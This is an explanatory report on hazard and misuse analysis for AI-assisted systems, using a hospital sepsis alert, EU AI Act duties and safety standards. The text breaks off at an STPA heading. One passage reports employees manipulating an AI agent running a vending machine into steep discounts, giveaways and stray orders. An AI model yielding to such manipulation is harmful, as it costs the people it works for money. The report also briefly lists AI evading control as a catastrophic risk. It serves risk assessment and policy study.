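# Hazard analysis and misuse analysis in assessing the safety of AI-assisted systems

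## Hazards, misuse and harm in AI-assisted systems

Hazard analysis identifies, before any accident, how a system could hurt someone while people use it for its intended purpose. Misuse analysis examines what happens when people use it in other ways, out of habit, haste or malice. Both apply to AI-assisted systems, which consist of an AI model and the software, people, procedures and organisation through which its outputs take effect.

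In a constructed example, a hospital uses a model to alert staff when a patient may have sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. A clinician then decides what to do. One evening a patient develops sepsis, but no alert comes. The nurse, who has seen the alert catch several cases that month, takes the lack of an alert as a good sign and turns to other patients. Treatment starts four hours late, and the patient is left with lasting kidney damage.

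*Harm* is injury or damage to people, property, the environment or, in some laws, fundamental rights. Here, the harm is the damage to the patient's kidneys. A *hazard* is a state or condition of the system that can lead to harm when circumstances are unfavourable. Here, the hazard is that a patient has sepsis and nobody is treating it. This hazard might not have led to harm if a doctor on rounds had spotted the patient within minutes. The model's miss and the nurse's false sense of safety are both causes of the hazard. A hazard usually has several causes, and a faulty monitor or a short-staffed shift could also have left the same patient untreated.

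Definitions of "hazard" vary. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define it as a "potential source of harm" in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for writers of standards. In a hospital, that would include infection itself. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adopts a narrower definition from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, for whom a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The narrower definition is more useful to an analyst because it focuses on states the hospital can do something about, such as patients going untreated, rather than on infection, which it cannot abolish.

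*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting that harm. Delay can greatly increase risk, as in sepsis, where mortality rises by about 8% with each hour that treatment is delayed, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*.

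A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, the hospital might require nurses to take blood pressure and temperature at fixed hours, whatever the screen shows. A nurse will still skip a round on some busy night, and the risk that remains after the mitigation is the *residual risk*. A system with residual risk can still count as safe, because ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They advise against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers tend to think the words promise no risk.

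All of this assumes an *intended use*, meaning the use, users and conditions that the provider states for the system. The sepsis alert's intended use is to prompt a clinician, who still makes the decision.

### Why analysts assess the system and not the model alone

The events in the hospital story could happen without the model malfunctioning. If a developer promises a model that catches 85% of sepsis cases, and it does, the model works as promised but still gives no alert for 15 of every 100 patients with sepsis.

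Safety engineers knew long before AI-assisted systems became common that accidents can happen without any component failing. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

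Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of a system's parts. An engineer can assess a valve's reliability by examining it on its own, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Accuracy figures for a model measure reliability in this sense.

Evidence from real sepsis alerts supports this. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals in many countries have used. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of what the model had learned reflected clinicians' own suspicion, so it performed worst when a warning would have been most useful. Staff at one large health system acknowledged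 only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

TREWS, an alert that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, did better, with lower sepsis mortality in a prospective trial at several sites. As Mirugwe acknowledges, the two products differ in training data, in what they predict and in the support hospitals gave them, so the comparison cannot prove that TREWS did better because it was designed around the ward's routine. But a buyer who knew only the 87% could not have foreseen the 13%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, lists other questions such a buyer should ask: who receives the alert, what threshold prompts escalation, and whether staff can manage the number of alerts. Studies address these questions inconsistently.

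AI developers often blur the distinction between system and component. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functioning and so push responsibility onto front-line developers or consumers. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) makes a similar criticism of the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds for a model and attach safeguards to each. Singhal considers this closer to security than to safety, because it checks whether one component stays within limits its developer set, and a company can fully comply with its framework while the deployed system remains unsafe. Singhal grants, however, that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can reduce real risk.

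Researchers disagree about how far a model's safety depends on context. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can ask a safety question about a model without specifying a context. Their exceptions include child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The reply is right about where to put measures. But training a model to refuse certain requests is a mitigation like any other, and analysts still need to look at the whole system to find out how much harm it prevents.

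### A person between output and effect

Some AI systems act with no human in the loop. Rismani and colleagues analysed an artificial pancreas, under development in Canada, in which an algorithm sets the insulin dose, so a wrong output becomes a wrong dose. Other systems, such as sepsis alerts, depend on a clinician to act. The clinician may catch the model's errors, but may also ignore a correct alert, misread it or see it too late, so the analysis has to cover workload, training and authority as well as software. Ten of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, described over-reliance or related biases, while others found clinicians dismissing alerts and distrusting the system.

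Evidence suggests that people reviewing an AI's output are more likely to miss a problem when the AI has missed it too. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, but 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Suppose a model misses 100 of every 1,000 patients with a disease. If the human check were independent, with a 2.7% miss rate, the reviewer would also miss about 3 of those 100. At the higher rates in the study, the reviewer would miss 21 to 33. The exact figures will not carry over from X-rays to a hospital ward, but an analyst who multiplies the two error rates as if they were independent can underestimate the missed cases by a factor of ten.

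Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was a simulation that gave wrong advice on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so the drop may differ in a working clinic.

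The readers in these experiments saw an explicit result, but the nurse in the hospital story saw only a screen with no alert. Researchers have so far theorised about that situation more than they have measured it. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, and expect it to grow as staff come to trust a system. A common remedy for over-reliance is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, but when no alert comes, there is no moment at which to ask for it. The tendency would also be hard to detect, because if the patient comes to harm, the incident report will show that a clinician missed a diagnosis and will not mention the AI.

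The person can also have less freedom to disagree with the system than it seems. Rismani and colleagues studied an early-warning system for sepsis in premature infants, under development in the Netherlands, in which a clinician formally makes the final decision. They point out that once a hospital requires its physicians to use the alert, the system constrains their decisions, even if it is labelled "decision support".

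### Three sources of harm

A traveller uses a translation app to read a medicine label, and the app translates "every twelve hours" as "every two hours". The app has failed in its intended use. To find failures like this, the analyst asks which states of the system could hurt someone even if everybody follows the instructions.

Foreseeable misuse is use that falls outside a system's intended use but can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a driver whose car steers itself within the lane may take both hands off the wheel to answer a message. The manual forbids this, but drivers are well known to do it. The analyst asks what ordinary users will do with the system when they are tired, hurried or mistaken about how it works. ISO/IEC tell designers to take known human behaviour into account, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities, though providers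 tend to call such misuse user error. Leveson adds that workers almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and usually for good reasons of time and workload. When employees "work to rule", following procedures exactly to put pressure on an employer without striking, output can collapse. Laws differ in how they test what a provider should have foreseen.

In deliberate misuse, someone wants to cause harm or gain unlawfully. For example, a swindler might have a chatbot write a friendly email that asks the reader to click on a link. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to show how little information the model has for detecting misuse. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better placed to stop the attack. The analyst therefore asks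 who would want to abuse the system, what it gives them that they could not easily get elsewhere, and at what points somebody could stop them. Past frequencies are a poor guide to these questions because attackers change their methods when a defence goes up.

The boundaries between these sources depend partly on what the provider has written. If the provider stated in the instructions for the sepsis alert that a missing alert does not rule out sepsis, the nurse who relied on the absence of an alert departed from the intended use in a foreseeable way. If the provider did not address the point, the same behaviour looks more like a failure in intended use. The patient is equally ill in both cases, so a sound analysis records the hazard under one heading or the other.

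### Where the two analyses come from

Hazard analysis grew out of military and aerospace engineering. From the 1940s, and later in the Apollo programme, engineers used failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each part of a design failing, and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the failures that could produce it. Leveson's 2004 paper recast accidents as failures of control over how parts interact, and the hazard-analysis method STPA is based on that account. Leveson (2026) observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete. Misuse analysis owes much to software security. Developers already wrote "use cases", short accounts of what a system should do for its users. In 1999 John McDermott and Chris Fox introduced the abuse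 case, which describes an interaction that ends in harm, and around the same time Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed the similar misuse case.

### The order of the work

Established safety practice begins by defining the scope of the system and its context and identifying hazards, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes in a discussion of frontier AI. Analysts of frontier AI have tended to start from the model's capabilities instead. For an AI-assisted system, analysts take the following steps and repeat them as they learn more.

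1. The analysts establish which laws and standards apply and whom they bind, which settles the duties to meet and the harms to consider.
2. They describe the system in its intended use, people and procedures included, and so obtain a map on which to look for hazards.
3. Working over that map, they enter each hazard and its causes in a hazard log, the record that will later also hold its rating, mitigations, evidence and owner.
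4. They go over the same map for foreseeable and deliberate misuse and add those scenarios to the log.
5. They use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do on a set of tasks, to learn how often the model errs and which misuses it could assist, and they carry the results into the ratings.
6. They rate each risk in the log and decide which ones are acceptable, which leaves a list of risks that need mitigation.
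7. They put mitigations in place, gather evidence that these work, and present the residual risk in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
8. Reviewers check that argument, and whenever the model, its users or its setting changes, the analysts return to the description of the system.

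## What laws and standards require, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to analyze hazards and misuse. In July 2026 the EU postponed that duty to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for others, and as of December 2026 it does not yet apply to any provider. Companies that sell medical software in Europe must already look for hazards and foreseeable misuse, and Californian law already requires the largest AI developers to assess a narrow set of catastrophes.

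Which analysis is compulsory depends on what the system is for and where people will use it. Most duties fall on the company that supplies the system under its own name, rather than on the people who use it. Standards such as ISO 14971 are voluntary, but they describe the analysis in more detail than the laws do, and companies commonly follow them to show a regulator that they have done it.

| Rule | Who does the analysis | What they must identify | Is misuse included? | Record | Status in December 2026 |
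|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | Documented risk management system | Law, but applies only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks and their sources | Yes, where it could cause large-scale harm | Under the Code of Practice, a safety framework and a report on each model | Law since 2 August 2025 |
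| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device manufacturers | Known and foreseeable hazards | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | Risk management plan for each device | Law since May 2021 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Yes, where it could cause a catastrophe | Published safety framework | Law since 1 January 2026 |
| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | Manufacturers who adopt it | Hazards in normal use and when something fails | Yes, intentional or not | Risk management file | Voluntary |
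| ISO 26262 (vehicles) | Carmakers and suppliers who adopt it | Hazards from malfunctions | Only as a situation in which a malfunction may occur | Hazard analysis and safety case | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 (vehicles) | Carmakers and suppliers who adopt it | Hazards from insufficient performance | Yes, except deliberate abuse | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Voluntary |
| prEN 18228 (AI systems) | Providers who adopt it | Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations | Yes, intentional or not | Risk management plan and file | Draft |

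### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows the current tests. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement.

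A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment of the risk of harm before the system goes on the market. Systems that profile people are not eligible for this exemption.

The *provider* is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. A company that buys a tool for ranking job applicants is a deployer. If it instead turns a general chatbot into such a tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for the analysis.

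The new provider will need facts that only the chatbot's developer has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, therefore obliges the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that this problem arises in practice. They worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a recruitment system built on another company's model. The provider of the finished system is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to prove it.

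The omnibus also delayed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, another law firm's summary. The legislators' main reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. This deadline appears in the law's paragraph on systems already on the market, so it may not apply to a new system launched for a public authority in 2029. Cooley, however, presents it as the deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

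Article 9 does not apply directly to some products. Cars and aircraft were already in this group, and the omnibus added machinery. The European Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For products that stay under the Act, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit because the product's own law already gives equal protection.

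### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system and to update it regularly. Take a program that ranks job applicants. Paragraph 2 sets out four steps:

1. The provider identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in the intended use. The program might rank women lower if they have taken a career break.
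2. The provider estimates and evaluates the risks, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A recruiter might read only the top ten applications, although the instructions require a look at all of them.
3. The provider evaluates other risks that show up in data gathered after the program goes on the market.
4. The provider adopts measures against the risks it identified in the first step.

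A provider could argue from the wording of these steps that it must rate the risk from the hasty recruiter but need not search for such cases or do anything about them, but this argument is weak. Misuse does appear in the second step and not in the first, and the fourth refers back only to the first. However, nobody can estimate a risk without first identifying it, and paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce risks "identified and evaluated" under all of paragraph 2. Recital 65, in the Act's preamble, also makes it plain that providers are meant to identify and mitigate risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

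Article 9(3) limits the work to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design and development or by supplying adequate technical information. This excludes few risks entirely, since a provider can nearly always write a warning. But the provider has little influence over how many staff a deployer puts on a shift or how much time they have. The Act requires the provider to consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use, but does not make it responsible for fixing the deployer's organisation. An analysis that meets Article 9 can therefore leave out causes of harm that an analysis of the whole system would include.

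Testing is one part of this process, and a good test score alone does not satisfy the other requirements. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The provider uses the tests to select suitable measures and to check that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Afterwards the provider must judge whether the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect children or other vulnerable groups. Providers who already run a risk management process under another EU law may combine the two.

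### What counts as foreseeable misuse

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The hasty recruiter is an example of human behaviour, while an example of interaction would be a second program that automatically rejects everyone in the bottom half of the ranking.

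Whether a use counts as misuse depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its promotional and sales materials as well as in the instructions. If a brochure for the sepsis alert promised that a ward would never miss another case, a nurse who relied on the absence of an alert to rule out sepsis would arguably be using the system as intended.

Recital 65 limits the search for misuse to what a provider can reasonably expect from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics and use of the particular system. ISO and IEC use the same phrase in their guides to product safety. The provider's instructions for use should describe foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks. The provider does not have to train the AI system further to deal with misuse, although the recital encourages providers to consider it.

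Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate, so an analyst cannot drop a scenario merely because someone would have to do it on purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard, adds to the Act's definition a note that foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The newest part of the Act supports this reading. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for the purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards that take foreseeable misuse into account. People seldom make such images by accident, so the legislators must have had deliberate misuse in mind. The European Union also counts foreseeable attempts to get round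 the safeguards as such misuse, as long as they need no significant technical modification.

The Act does not specify how hard a provider must search for foreseeable harms. On one reading, the effort should grow with the possible harm, so a provider could hardly ever claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. A second, economic reading borrows from negligence law and lets the provider stop when further searching would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The readings differ most over rare disasters, where another month of searching will probably find nothing. For a system that could kill someone, the first reading is safer to follow, because a court will examine the search after the harm has happened.

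### The draft standard

The Act requires providers to identify risks but does not specify how. The EU has left much of that to prEN 18228, a standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry with extracts from the text, gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry (when national standards bodies comment) and 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Providers that follow the standard are not legally presumed to have met the Act's requirements until the standard is final and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

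The draft sets out the analysis in much more detail than Article 9. The provider first establishes the intended purpose, then the foreseeable misuse, then the characteristics of the system that bear on risk, before identifying hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. It then estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system, controls the risks and reviews the result, keeping a plan and a file throughout. The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify the acceptable levels. The draft's introduction allows for other standards and regulations to require specific methods.

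The draft uses the broad ISO/IEC definition of a hazard, and defines a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Leveson's narrower hazards, such as a patient with untreated sepsis, are closer to the draft's hazardous situations. An analyst who uses Leveson's definition should translate the hazard entries into the draft's terms before giving them to an assessor who uses the draft.

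In the draft, harm includes interference with a fundamental right, even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. The extracts published by iTeh Standards give covert surveillance as the example. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can also injure people or interfere with their rights. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrotechnical association, identifies the addition of fundamental rights as the main step beyond traditional standards such as ISO 14971. Providers will have to decide when a risk of discrimination or intrusion into privacy is acceptable, which engineers of physical products have rarely had to do.

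VDE also explains that the standard ranks safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. VDE sees no such priority in Article 9, although paragraph 5 comes close to one. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, and reserves other controls for risks they cannot eliminate. A provider who relies on a warning in the manual should be ready to explain why a design change was not feasible.

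### Medical devices and vehicles

Medical device manufacturers have worked under similar rules for years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires them to identify known and foreseeable hazards and to evaluate the risks during both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Most manufacturers do this by following ISO 14971. Under that standard, they keep a risk management file that documents the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, its hazards in normal operation and when something fails, and the sequences of events that could expose someone to those hazards.

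Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality rules for medical devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to document how they manage risk while designing and making a product. The FDA recognises ISO 14971 as a suitable method for managing risk but does not require it. FDA guidance is also not binding. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers submit a risk assessment and consider the harm that can result when users lack information or find it unclear.

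Suppose a company sells the sepsis alert to hospitals in the EU. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, and software for a condition as dangerous as sepsis needs an outside assessment. The company is therefore the manufacturer under device law and the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. It must already analyse hazards and foreseeable misuse, and from 2 August 2028 it must also cover fundamental rights, for instance by examining whether the alert misses more cases in some ethnic groups than in others.

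The hospital is the deployer and has no analysis to do under Article 9, but VDE points out that it must still make sure that staff follow the instructions and keep the monitoring and controls working. If it had developed the model itself and used it under its own name, it would have to check whether the provider's duties apply to it. Either way, the analysts begin with two kinds of harm to consider, injury to patients and interference with their rights.

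Vehicle engineers divide hazard analysis between two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as when a camera works as designed but fails to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting lane-keeping software and no longer watching the road. Many AI failures are of the kind that ISO 21448 covers. For example, a sepsis model can perform as promised and still miss patients.

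The medical device and car industries treat deliberate misuse differently. ISO 14971, like prEN 18228, covers intentional misuse that is readily predictable from how people behave. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, and carmakers handle attacks on vehicle software under separate cybersecurity standards. A team that brings a method from one industry to the other should check that its analysis still covers deliberate misuse.

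### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that stems from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market or society, and can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and according to Cooley, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

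Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, so testing alone is not enough to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, explains how to meet the duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe its two tracks for finding risks. On the first, the provider starts from the model's capabilities, considers how they are likely to show themselves in use, and checks which of the resulting risks count as systemic. On the second, it must examine four specified risks whatever the first track produces:

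- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The provider then combines model evaluations with scenarios of how harm could occur, estimates of that harm, and monitoring after release. Evaluators must also test the model as part of a larger system, for example as an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. Independent outside evaluators take part. In deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the provider must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and for improvements in what the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

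This is closer to hazard analysis than capability tests are, because a scenario has to connect what the model can do to somebody's injury. But it does not replace the work of those who build on the model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of tools and surroundings. They also argue that the developer is better placed to handle some faults, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data. A hospital supplier that builds on a general-purpose model can reuse the developer's findings about such faults, but it still has to study the ward where its system will be used.

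### How far foresight must reach

A competent team can list the likely misuses of a sepsis alert in a few days. Doing the same for a general assistant that writes, plans and programs is much harder, because people could use it for almost anything. Providers can argue that the Act ties their duties to the purpose they specify, and that nobody can analyse every job a customer might give such a system. The counterargument is that, on that reading, a company could sell a system it knows people will use to screen job applicants, forbid that use in its terms of service, and avoid the analysis.

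Gardhouse and colleagues report that the law was unsettled on when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk until the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026. Under the draft, such a system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

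This is a sensible compromise, but it settles only whether a system is high-risk, not how many misuses the provider must study once it is. It also gives a cautious company an incentive to cut examples of high-risk uses from its marketing, which would make the system no safer. The recent ban on intimate images suggests a more workable test for particular harms. An analyst can try the system to see whether ordinary users can produce the outcome repeatedly without significantly modifying it.

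The Act is also harder to apply to AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents. In their view, it rests on the assumptions that a system has clear limits when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that its makers and users have clearly separate roles. But an agent can be given new tools and combine them in ways that none of the companies involved planned.

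They cite an experiment to show how easily people can exploit an agent. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts without it recognising the exploitation. A later version with better oversight did well at Anthropic, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, and the customers' behaviour was easy to foresee. But Article 9 would not have required anyone to foresee it, because running a vending machine is not an Annex III use.

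The Act's defenders point out that its definition of misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, and that Article 9 requires providers to keep updating the analysis with data from actual use, which suits a system whose behaviour changes. They also note that the omnibus improves the flow of information between companies, and that the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against misuse, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge.

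The first two replies apply only if the agent is a high-risk system, and the duty to share information arises mainly when someone is building such a system. The Code covers only the most capable models and very large-scale harm. An agent that helps a swindler defraud pensioners one at a time could fall outside both sets of rules. The criticism is therefore stronger for ordinary crime than for catastrophes. A company that deploys such an agent should analyse how it could be misused, even where the Act does not require this.

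### California's law and company frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations they apply and how they use outside evaluators. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

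The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers deliberate misuse but not a missed case of sepsis. Developers must describe how they take account of recognised standards, but the law does not prescribe a method of hazard analysis.

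AI companies began writing their frameworks voluntarily and could revise or ignore them as they liked. Under SB 53, a large developer can still revise its framework, but it must publish the change with its reasons, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow what it has published. The company chooses most of the content, so a vague framework creates few enforceable obligations.

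The capability thresholds that Singhal criticises, such as one for help with biological weapons, determine when a company adds protection, but they do not show how the company arrived at its list of dangers or looked for others. Anyone judging a framework built on such thresholds should check whether it names a structured method for finding hazards, such as STPA or fault tree analysis, and whether the company keeps a record linking each hazard to its causes and controls. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether a danger is missing because the company ruled it out or because nobody looked for it.

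## Describing the system and finding its hazards

Before looking for hazards, analysts write down the system's intended use, its users, the conditions in which it should work, the boundary between it and its surroundings, and the losses to avoid. A *loss* means losing something that the people concerned value, such as life, health, privacy or reputation.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises analysts to draw the system boundary around the parts that designers have some control over. In its example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material may kill people if the wind carries it towards a city. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard and leave the wind outside the boundary.

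Developers only partly control the model in an AI-assisted system, because they choose the data and the training method but not what the model learns. Rismani and colleagues therefore draw their boundaries around activities in which somebody can make a different decision, such as preparing the training data or using the output on a ward.

### Stating the operating conditions

Makers of self-driving cars state the operating conditions in an *operational design domain*, which specifies where and when the car should be able to drive itself. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes such a domain for AI systems in general. Road types and weather mean little for a program that ranks job applicants, so Khlaaf replaces them with five categories:

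- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including those whose data trained the model
- the parts through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- the assets an organisation needs to protect, such as data, money and equipment

Analysts combine these categories and ask what hazards each combination could produce. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the part is the training data and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier was trained on too few images of darker skin, so it may misclassify a cancer as harmless.

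Khlaaf also wants the description to specify the role of any "human in the loop", and lists nine possibilities. A hospital that writes only "a clinician reviews the alert" doesn't say whether the clinician is supposed to catch the model's errors or only take responsibility for them.

A general-purpose model has no fixed domain. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its safety in general, and that nobody should start by trying. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Developers should likewise assess each intended use separately, even when a risk recurs across uses, because its source and consequences can differ.

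This works well for a company that builds a product for one purpose, but it is less helpful for a public chatbot, whose users never declare a purpose. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with a platform that generates images from text. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for deciding whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they analysed how an artist makes and publishes one storyboard. A chatbot's developer could analyse a sample of common and dangerous uses in the same way, but would have to acknowledge that the sample leaves out other uses.

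### The sepsis alert described

The description of the sepsis alert fits in a short table.

| Item | Description |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To prompt ward staff to check an adult inpatient for sepsis. A doctor decides on diagnosis and treatment. |
| Users | Nurses, who see the alert beside the patient's name on the ward screen, and doctors, whom the nurses call |
| Operating conditions | Adult general wards, day and night, where staff enter a full set of vital signs at least every four hours. Not children's wards, maternity or intensive care. |
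| Inside the boundary | The model, the records it reads, the ward screen, nurses, doctors, the hospital's rules and staffing, and the supplier's updates |
| Outside the boundary | The infection itself and the number of patients who arrive |
| Losses | L1: A patient dies or suffers injury. L2: A patient suffers discrimination or loses privacy. L3: Staff lose time that other patients need. |

Under the system's operating conditions, staff will sometimes enter vital signs late. The analysts need to ask what the screen should show when this happens, because the description does not specify it.

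### STPA, step by step

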